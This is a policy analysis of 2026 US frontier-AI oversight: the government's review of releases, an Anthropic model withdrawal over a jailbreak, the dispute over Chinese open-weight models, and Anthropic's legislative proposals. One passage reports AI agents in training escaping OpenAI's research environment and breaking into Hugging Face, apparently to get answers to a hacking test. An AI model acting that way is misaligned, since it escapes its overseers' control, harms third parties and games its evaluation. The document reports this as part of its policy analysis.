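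Anthropic was therefore right that ability had jumped, though its announcement didn't make clear which ability. The case for restricting Mythos rests on the exploits it can write. Even that case is temporary, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. A June commentary in Lawfare called it somewhat likely that people would be running open-weight models of similar ability on desktop computers in a year or two.

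The best evidence that the danger was real came in July, from an incident that embarrassed OpenAI, a closed lab. Nanos and colleagues recount how AI agents that OpenAI was training got out of its research environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face said it investigated with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because Anthropic's models refused to help. Nanos and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face may have said this to promote its own business. If its account is accurate, safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered a victim's investigation, and an open model allowed it to proceed.

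### Voluntary review and a compulsory withdrawal

The US government began to take part in release decisions on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a new executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government before any other outside partner. Participation is voluntary, and the order allows the government up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. By its own terms, the order does not create a licensing requirement.

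Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign citizen from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers because complying customer by customer would have been difficult. The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, which officials thought an adversary could exploit. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after showing the government how Fable's filters worked and where they fell short.

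OpenAI had a milder experience, initially limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says the administration also stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing at one point. He thinks no sane developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first.

In October, Lawfare published an analysis titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. "De facto licensing" is a fair description. Under a licensing system, a company asks permission, officials can refuse or delay it, and a company that goes ahead anyway faces consequences. Developers now show their models to the government, which held back GPT-5.6, and the directive against Anthropic demonstrated what can happen to a model that officials consider unsafe.

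This arrangement lacks most of the features that make licensing tolerable for companies, which normally know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives officials access to models under powers set out in a published law. A US developer cannot learn from any public document whether its next model falls above the classified threshold. The largest labs can ask officials they already deal with, but a newcomer may not know which officials to contact.

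### When the accused company is the first one hit

The June directive is strong evidence that Anthropic had not captured its regulator at that point, since a company in control of the rules would not lose its two newest models three days after launching them. But Sacks and LeCun accused Anthropic of seeking capture, and the directive is weak evidence against that charge because a company can seek capture and fail.

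Anthropic's relations with the administration were also unusually bad. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and RUSI thinks the government was making a public example of it. Hostility towards Anthropic may therefore have contributed to the directive, alongside security policy, but it doesn't explain the delay to GPT-5.6.

According to Leicht, Sacks fought the original version of the June order but won only a small delay and a shorter review period. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up the issue partly because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. If so, some of the pressure for federal review came from small banks that feared AI and had no stake in which lab led the market.

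Anthropic's warnings probably did make officials more nervous, which hurt the company. Lawfare's June commentary advised Anthropic to "shut up about how dangerous its models are". A lab that exaggerates a threat now risks the government believing it and taking the product off the market.

Competitors gained in the meantime. Fortune reported that the suspension made customers, especially in Europe, see a risk in depending on American frontier models for anything essential, and that many more American companies were talking about open-source models. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. LeCun opposed the withdrawal of Anthropic's models too, which is some evidence that he is sincere. TechCentral.ie reported that at a trade fair in Paris he compared it to banning the printing press.

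Review may not hurt the leading labs in the long run. RUSI notes that being a trusted government partner can help a company win contracts and fend off competitors. A month's wait also does less harm to a lab with several models on sale than to a challenger whose only new product is under review. According to press reports quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta were increasingly worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions and so secure their own lead. Those four companies are among the richest in the world, so this part of the argument over regulatory capture is between incumbents.

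### Whether to review open models before release

The federal review apparently does not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. The campaign seems to have won an exemption for all open models, including American ones. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run these models, so if Anthropic's interest in regulation is suspect, Nvidia's interest in the exemption is equally suspect.

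MacCarthy thinks that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that exempting them from review makes no sense. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would be odd if publishing the weights excused the new version from tests that the old one would have to pass.

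MacCarthy also answers two objections. One is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. He replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true but understates the difference, since a closed developer can watch for fine-tuning on its own servers and cut off the customer. A better reply would be that reviewers should test open models with their safeguards removed, because a criminal would use that version.

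The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a model that fails review, since copies spread within minutes. MacCarthy says the law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and that this would drive a banned model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary businesses. He hopes cooperation with China would deal with offshore copies. These measures would limit casual misuse but do little against a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one copy and has its own computers. To keep the model from such a service, the government would have to review it before release.

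The hardest problem is deciding what an open model must do to pass review. Leicht observes that the administration accepted Fable 5 because its filters block dangerous requests, an approach that will never work for open models. If reviewers held open models to the same standard, one as capable as Fable would fail however careful its developer had been. Extending the current review to open models would then effectively ban publishing any that capable, which MacCarthy says he does not want. Reviewers could avoid this by judging an open model on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. More open models would then pass as more models reached Fable's level.

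Leicht also doubts that officials who accept the security argument against open weights will apply it only to open models. They can also ask whether paying customers might distil or jailbreak a closed model, or whether thieves might steal it from a poorly guarded data centre. Labs can only answer that these things are unlikely or would take time, and he doesn't expect that answer to satisfy an intelligence agency. On this view, closed labs that encourage fear of open models also strengthen the security case against their own.

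He thinks more government control is inevitable and wants to spread it among civilian agencies, Congress and independent testers, so that intelligence agencies do not hold all of it. He advises defenders of open models to work on ways to remove dangerous abilities so that users cannot easily train them back in. RUSI's main demand, which is more modest, is that whoever decides who gets access should publish the criteria and give those refused some recourse.

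The administration had not met that demand by early November 2026, when The Information reported that it was still refusing to release information about the review framework. Outsiders have had to infer even the exemption for open models, and a developer planning to publish weights has no official text that confirms it.

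## The July 2026 dispute over a ban on Chinese open-weight models

The federal review of frontier models did not cover open-weight models, but some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese ones. Their plans became public in July 2026. The dispute that followed was about both security and whether the closed labs wanted the government to remove their cheapest competitors.

### Eleven days in July

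Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion weights, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Four days later, Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that momentum for a ban was growing inside the administration. In 2025, officials had considered several measures, including putting Chinese labs on the Entity List and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about innovation had blocked these plans, but some had since left. Not all of Axios's sources expected an outright ban. One described something "slower and more durable", in which procurement rules, threats and public pressure would persuade companies to drop the models.

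Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that week. An OpenAI spokesperson nevertheless said that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness. The day before the article appeared, David Sacks had written that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

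On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. PPC Land counted 77 organisations behind it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories, and coverage soon focused on their absence. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on the company's website. A later version of the letter, on Microsoft's website, lists about 270 signatories.

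Officials who favoured a ban cited cybersecurity, but the best public evidence did not justify special concern about K3. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### The signatories' case

The letter does not mention China. Its signatories defend open weights in general and want the United States to lead in them, whereas the officials were considering action against Chinese models. A government could ban Chinese models and still encourage American ones. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, so a ban in July would have removed much of what the signatories wanted to protect.

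They argue that open weights increase competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among labs. The argument is convincing from a buyer's point of view. Any company with servers can host an open model, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A closed developer can charge more because nobody else can offer its model without permission.

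The signatories also want customers to have more control. A business with its own copy of a model can adapt it, keep its data in-house and carry on if the supplier changes its terms. Anthropic's customers, who had no copy of their own, had just lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of the government's June order.

The letter's security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Its best example is the break-in at Hugging Face that month. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that Claude's safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". A closed lab can meet this need by relaxing the safeguards for security professionals, as Anthropic did more widely in October. But the lab then decides who counts as a professional, and a company under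 attack may not have time to apply.

Finally, the signatories warn that a few closed models create single points of failure, because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The risk of a breach is an argument for better lab security rather than for publishing the weights, since publication gives everyone what a breach would give only to the thief. The point about failure is stronger, since a fault in one closed model affects all its customers at once, but popular open models can spread faults too. A flaw in Qwen would carry over into many of the products built on it, and Alibaba could not repair them all.

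The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of weights they release. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They do not say what evidence would make a restriction timely, the question Amodei took up.

### Amodei's three measures

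Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He gave two reasons why stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government would not need to publish its model, and the most dangerous model might go straight from the lab to China's army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open weights probably make this more likely, but a ban on business use would miss the people responsible, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

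He proposed three measures instead. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation. Developers should have to safety-test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

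| Issue | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Against | Against |
| Competition and customer control | Open weights improve both | Agrees, though on competition only "for some use cases" |
| Distillation | Legitimate technique, with targeted remedies for unlawful extraction | Crack down on industrial-scale operations |
| Developing safeguards | Openness helps | Openness may well make it harder |
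| Attack and defence | Wide access helps defenders | Wide access may help attackers more |
| Testing before release | Supports testing, but does not ask for a compulsory regime | Compulsory for all sufficiently capable models |
| Chip sales to China | Not mentioned | Stop them |

Their disagreement about attack and defence depends on the field. The letter's examples all come from computing, where a company that learns of a software flaw can often repair it within days, so a model that finds flaws may help attackers and defenders about equally. Amodei's example is biology, where he fears a model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own examples, which would justify treating a model's biological abilities more strictly than its hacking abilities.

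### Would the measures amount to a ban?

Two critics thought that Amodei had rejected a ban in name only. Masnick wrote in his Techdirt headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and warned that restrictions would guarantee that developers built the next generation of software on foreign tools. The blogger Xe Iaso claimed more specifically that mandatory testing is "functionally a ban". In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, written in late July and published in September, Iaso (2026) predicted that testing would confine progress to big companies' labs.

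The chip controls don't restrict publication, and an American developer of open models could still buy all the chips it could afford. But the controls would reduce the supply of Chinese models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so American companies that rely on its models would wait longer for new versions. Masnick is right that this would make the available open models worse, at least until other developers caught up, but the controls would not ban any models.

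Iaso doubted that the controls would work for long, because Huawei's chips were already within 60% of Nvidia's in early 2025. But the Jamestown Foundation says that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that China cannot make enough Huawei chips. Moonshot's own forecast suggests that foreign chips still matter a great deal.

Action on distillation would also leave publication legal, and a law aimed at false identities would spare most honest developers.

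Compulsory testing is the measure that could work as a ban on large open models near the frontier, depending on what the tests required. Iaso's own examples do not show this, because they involve a Qwen model small enough to run at home, which summarises chat messages and uses simple tools. A law that exempted less capable models would almost certainly exempt that one.

### Tests that an open-weight model could pass

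Amodei did not say what result would count as a pass, or what should happen to a model that failed. A regulator could choose from several standards, which would treat the same model very differently depending on whether its developer published the weights.

| What the regulator asks | If the developer publishes the weights | If the developer keeps the model closed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests as supplied? | Can pass, but users can remove the refusals | Can pass |
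| Can the developer monitor users and withdraw the model? | Always fails | Can pass |
| Is the model harmless with all its safeguards removed? | Passes if it lacks dangerous abilities | Passes if it lacks dangerous abilities |
| Is it acceptably safe in the form that people will actually get? | Passes if it lacks dangerous abilities and nobody can easily restore them | Can pass with good filters and monitoring |
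| Does it add much danger to what people can already download? | Passes if similar open models exist | Passes if similar open models exist, or if its filters work |

An open developer could easily pass a test of whether its model refuses harmful requests, but the test would be nearly useless to the public because others can remove the model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says that someone can do this to one of the strongest Chinese open models with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A test of whether the developer can control its model after release would effectively ban open models, since no developer can recall one after publishing it, even if the model is harmless.

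Requiring a model to be harmless without safeguards would treat open and closed developers alike, but it would keep the best closed models off the market. Fable 5 depends on its filters, so Anthropic is unlikely to want this standard. Amodei's wording fits the fourth standard best, because he wrote that testing should show whether open models pose more risk and "whether that risk can be mitigated".

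Under that standard, a developer could publish any model that lacked the relevant abilities, so the critics would be wrong about most models. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer could sell filtered access but could not publish the weights. The critics would be right about these models, because closed labs would have that part of the market to themselves. This may be the correct result, since the public has good reason to object to a downloadable model of that kind, but it is also what a company that sells closed access would choose.

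An open developer might pass a regulator's test by removing dangerous abilities from its model. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio, another company, on training models in modules, which may make open weights safer. As a hypothetical example, a regulator might give testers $100,000 to restore a missing ability. A model that merely refuses to discuss viruses would fail if removing the refusals cost $5,000, while one that never learned the relevant biology would pass if teaching it cost $1 million. The result therefore depends on the testers' budget, and a regulator who assumed an attacker with unlimited money would fail every model.

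Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biological viruses. A model has to recognise a flaw in a program to repair it, so removing this skill would make the model less useful to ordinary programmers. Companies want open models largely for programming, so a strict cyber test could exclude the ones they value most.

A careful tester would also demand a wider safety margin from a lab that publishes its model's weights, and so cannot correct the model after release, than from a closed lab.

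Marginal risk, the last standard in the table, is the most generous to open developers. It would let an American lab publish a model with a dangerous ability only after a Chinese lab had published an equal one. American open models could therefore match China's but not overtake them, which should be hard to accept for anyone who wants the United States to lead in open weights.

### Equal tests and models that nobody submits

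Just Security replies to the critics that requiring all models to pass a test does not amount to banning any of them. Under its proposal, models could enter the American market only after passing assessments of cyber risk, biological risk and loss of human control, whether they were open or closed, Chinese or American. MacCarthy uses a similar principle in Tech Policy Press to argue for reviewing open models.

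This is a good answer to the claim that testing is a ban by definition. Most developers could submit their models, pass and publish. But a rule that applies equally to all developers can still have very unequal effects, as the second standard in the table shows. To avoid this, the regulator would have to ask every developer about the danger from its model, and not about a power that only closed developers have.

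Chinese models raise a problem that neither Just Security's principle nor Amodei's post resolves. Moonshot may decline to submit its next model for testing, or release one that fails. If American companies can still use the model, the test does little to control the danger and mainly burdens American developers. If they cannot, the government has banned a Chinese open model for American businesses, which is the measure Amodei said would do nothing about misuse. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate because it does not want AI-made biological weapons either. That hope is reasonable for biology but much less so for hacking, because each government wants to be better at it than the other.

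An outright ban could also be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download copies of the weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. MacCarthy proposes acting against the large hosts, but that would not reach the people Amodei worries about.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It favoured basing regulation on what models can do and which controls are enforceable, rather than on openness itself.

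### Release in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had proposed a compromise a year earlier. Its paper *Beyond the Binary* recommended deciding how openly to release each model according to its risk. A developer would publish a model when there was credible evidence that its risks could be managed, and withhold it or restrict access when there was a credible threat of misuse. The paper noted that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, which makes a single rule for "open models" hard to defend.

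A developer could share a model's weights with selected researchers, hospitals or security firms, which is a middle option between publishing the weights and only selling access to the model. These recipients would get most of the benefits that the letter's signatories describe, including privacy and the freedom to modify the model.

But such a model may leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. Licences won't prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* notes that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. If a model is dangerous enough to restrict, every recipient would need to protect it well against theft. A university department could not meet anything like RAND's SL3, so the middle tier would favour large institutions unless a government or lab provided secure machines that outsiders could use.

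Tiers are still better than a single threshold, because a developer whose model just misses the standard for publication can still release it in a more restricted tier. They work better for models whose risks testers are unsure about than for models that are clearly dangerous.

### The interests on both sides

Many of the letter's signatories make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amodei's proposal to end chip sales to China would cost it business. Nvidia also has reason to dispute a White House official's claim that Moonshot trained K3 on banned Nvidia chips, and its chief executive did so, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. Together AI, Fireworks AI, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that customers use to run open models. Hugging Face distributes the models' files.

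Application companies want cheap models. DoorDash, which signed the letter, told congressional investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company using that many Chinese models would object to a ban regardless of its views on safety.

Some signatories have interests on both sides. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) notes that Amazon hosts open models but is also Anthropic's largest investor. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, so a ban on their Chinese competitors would have helped them. Their signatures are some evidence that not every closed lab wanted a ban, but the evidence is weak because they signed only after people noticed their absence, and the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model.

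Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and would gain if free ones disappeared. It was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American labs from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

His three measures would all benefit Anthropic to some degree. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals, action on distillation protects its product, and a strict test could keep the strongest open models off the market. But he rejected the measure that would have protected the company most directly, and he wanted tests that would also apply to Anthropic and exempt small developers. By the criterion drawn from Stigler's work on oil quotas, that counts in his favour.

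Axios reported on 20 July that an unnamed source close to the administration said leading AI labs "or their allies" had come forward every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If confirmed, the claim would change this assessment, because a gap between a company's public position and its private lobbying is the kind of evidence needed to support the motive claim. But the source did not name a lab, and an "ally" could be an independent researcher or a think tank that no lab had asked to act.

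Financial ties explain why the two sides took up the subject, but they do not establish whether wide access to a virus-making model would help attackers more than defenders. Nvidia and Anthropic could each be right or wrong about that for reasons unrelated to their revenue.

### The House report

The administration did not impose the ban that people had feared in July. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the White House's unpublished review framework explicitly left released open models unrestricted. In September, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

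The Republican chairmen of two House committees presented the most detailed official case against Chinese models on 20 November. Their investigation had begun in April, before K3 existed, with questions to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation also examined whether American open models gave companies a real alternative.

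The investigators found that American companies were already using Chinese models in their ordinary business. Each day, Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system would take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so spending figures would not measure how much American companies depend on their models.

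The chairmen compare this with the Chinese telecoms equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly fair, because Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Alibaba cannot switch off copies it has already given away, but it can stop publishing new versions or change the licence. The chairmen say that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They also worry that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not catch, which is a reasonable concern about any model whose training nobody outside the developer has seen.

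The House report gives more reason to worry about hacking than the government's July tests of K3 did. An American developer, unnamed in the report, said that by September Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell five months earlier. The developer may have an interest in saying so. The chairmen add that NIST called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports the claim that it is strong at hacking but not the comparison with Mythos.

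They also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on business use in the United States would not have stopped that attacker, as Amodei had argued.

The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they did not ask for a general ban. Their 12 recommendations, several of which Smalley (2026) lists in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also include an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from, and a list of the AI components in each product. A start-up could keep using Qwen but would need another model for government customers. That is a real cost for a small company, which might have to maintain two versions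 of its product, but it is a narrower burden than a ban and does not restrict American developers who publish their weights.

### Trading legal protection for open weights

In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), published by the US think tank Manhattan Institute, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a way to supply the missing American models. The leading labs want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Congress would grant this protection to labs that promised to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

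This answers the charge against lab security more directly than an exemption does, because a lab that wanted help protecting its secrets would have to give competitors something in return. A fixed schedule would also help customers, who cannot plan around American labs' occasional open releases now.

The trade has some weaknesses. The labs can already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, so they may not value the safe harbour enough to give away a model for it. A lab could also release a model just capable enough to qualify. Free models from Anthropic or Google would be welcome at DoorDash but very unwelcome at a start-up such as Reflection, which has to make money from its own open models. Congress would also need to decide what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If the lab keeps the safe harbour, it has an incentive to fail, and if it loses the safe harbour,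 the evaluators will come under pressure to pass dangerous models.

### Restrictions in late November

As of late November, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but in June the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

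Adding a lab to the Entity List would probably affect American users less than Axios's July report suggested. The list restricts what Americans may send to a company, and someone who downloads a published model sends the company very little. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Hugging Face used one of its models in July. A listing would mostly affect the lab's chip purchases, though it might also deter cautious customers.

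Pressure is now on how Chinese labs make their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the Commerce Department and American labs clamping down at the same time, the department through its November rule on chips and the labs through defences against distillation. These are two of the three measures in Amodei's post. The third, compulsory testing of all capable models, would need an act of Congress.

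## Anthropic's proposals for a federal AI law

Anthropic has made unusually specific proposals for a federal law on capable AI models. In June 2026 it published its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a set of recommendations written mainly for the federal government. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. Critics said that the framework would burden Anthropic's challengers and that the draft bill would barely burden Anthropic itself.

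Other leading labs were also proposing rules for themselves. OpenAI published its blueprint eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's document gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure danger. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers now has a blueprint for federal legislation.

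### What the June framework asks for

The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the revenue and spending thresholds exclude small companies. Because training may get cheaper, Anthropic says "it may make sense" to introduce a threshold based on what models can do.

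Covered companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish the results, along with a report on overall risk every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each company would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, get access to its most capable models and publish a review.

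The security duty would cover training computers, internal processes and outside partners' access as well as the model weights. Defences would have to hold against outsiders and insiders and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Companies would regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and would tell a government agency what kinds they found. They would have 15 days to report a theft of weights. They would have to report it even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than California's SB 53.

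Anthropic did not ask Congress for any of RAND's security levels, although its own policy recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models reach certain abilities. A company that wanted to use security to raise its rivals' costs would probably have asked for SL4 by name. But the proposal's vague wording also suits Anthropic, whose current standard does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. A lenient regulator could accept what Anthropic already does, although a strict one could demand more than it now promises.

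The framework does not mention open-weight models, but it would cover a company like Meta that spends billions on AI and releases the weights of some of its models. The security duty would require little of such a company once it had released a model. The rules on dangerous models would be harder for it to satisfy than for a closed developer, as with SB 1047. The agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account, and could restrict access to a model already in use.

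### Overhead that becomes a moat

The security researcher Niels Provos set out the entrenchment argument in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (July 2026). He argues that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists, and that if the law makes these a condition of selling a frontier model, they become a barrier to competitors that do not yet have them. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the requirement adds little to the leader's costs, so even a moderate burden on rivals could work in the leader's favour.

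Anthropic had made a similar point in favor of SB 53 when it endorsed it, writing that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed.

Provos accepts that the framework's thresholds exempt small labs. He objects that a well-funded challenger would cross them just as it became a serious competitor, and that the $1 billion spending test could cover a lab before it had earned anything. He also thinks the rules would protect Anthropic's prices. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Z.AI charged $1.40 and $4.40 for its open-weight GLM 5.2. But he concedes that the current financial thresholds may exempt Chinese developers such as Z.AI and Moonshot, so the rules would not necessarily delay the cheapest substitutes.

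The law firm Mishcon de Reya was more favourable about Amodei's July post, which proposed similar compulsory testing. Its *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says that a well-funded lab could handle the proposed requirements more easily than a small open-source team. It also calls exempting smaller developers "the right structure", which it considers a genuine attempt to meet the objection. It still cautions that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone.

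An exemption for small teams does not protect medium-sized challengers, the companies Provos is worried about. The harm to them would depend on when they cross each threshold.

### When a new lab would cross each threshold

Five days after Provos wrote, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main House bill on AI safety, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has three tiers.

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report serious incidents, including theft of weights, within 72 hours.
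- A "large" developer has also, over the past 36 months, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit.
- A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed organisation to assess continually whether its safety measures are adequate.

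Suppose a new lab raises money easily but takes time to find customers. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Largest training run (operations) | AI spending | AI revenue | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^24 | $0.3 billion | None | None |
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | $1.2 billion | None | Anthropic's framework, with all its duties |
| 3 | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | FRONTIER's lower two tiers, SB 53's lighter duties |
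| 4 | 10^27 | $4 billion | $0.6 billion | SB 53's heavier duties |
| 5 | 3 × 10^27 | $6 billion | $2 billion | None |
| 6 | 10^28 | $10 billion | $5 billion | FRONTIER's top tier |

Anthropic's framework would require this lab to hire an outside evaluator to assess its risks in year 2, before it had sold anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would need an auditor in year 3 to check that it was following its own safety framework, but would not need a licensed assessor to evaluate that safety framework until year 6. If complying with Anthropic's rules cost $100 million a year, that would be 8% of the lab's spending in year 2, compared with 1% for a rival that spent $10 billion. Provos is right that Anthropic's framework reaches challengers early and imposes all its requirements at once.

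The spending test also makes sense for safety, because a lab with no customers can still be a target for thieves or terrorists. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) explains that an earlier draft of the House bill used revenue alone, so a rich lab with nothing to sell could train frontier models and have no obligations under the bill. Its example is SSI, the lab of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which it says was worth $32 billion.

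The FRONTIER Act deals with the problem better than Anthropic's framework because its duties grow with the company. The Canary Institute estimates that only about five companies would be in the top tier, so the most demanding duty would fall on the leaders. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but never lower them. This protects challengers, but it will become a weakness if dangerous models get cheap to train. The Canary Institute wants officials to be able to lower the computing threshold.

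Anthropic's suggested capability test would address cheap, dangerous models, but the company did not say whether the existing financial test would remain. If it did, a start-up with $50 million and a very dangerous model would still be exempt. Without it, the start-up would have the same obligations as Anthropic. Provos assumes that a capability test would eventually have to cover foreign open-weight models too. Since nobody can recall those models, he says, the government would have to restrict hosting, distribution or business use in the United States. In July, Amodei rejected restricting business use.

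### What Anthropic would give up

The framework would impose substantial duties on Anthropic. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and an agency that found serious failings could stop the company from releasing new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all face these rules from the first day. OpenAI and Google have their own safety teams and lawyers, so the framework would do little to protect Anthropic from its strongest American competitors.

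A legal duty also constrains even a company that already does what the law requires, because it can no longer choose to stop. Anthropic presents this as an advantage. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes its view that under California's law, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic's own record supports the argument, since it narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and in February 2026 turned its most demanding security measures into recommendations for the industry.

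The framework might not have prevented either change. Each company would write its own safety framework and would only have to describe how it makes changes. The FRONTIER Act is stricter, because officials would set minimum requirements and a company that made a significant change would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

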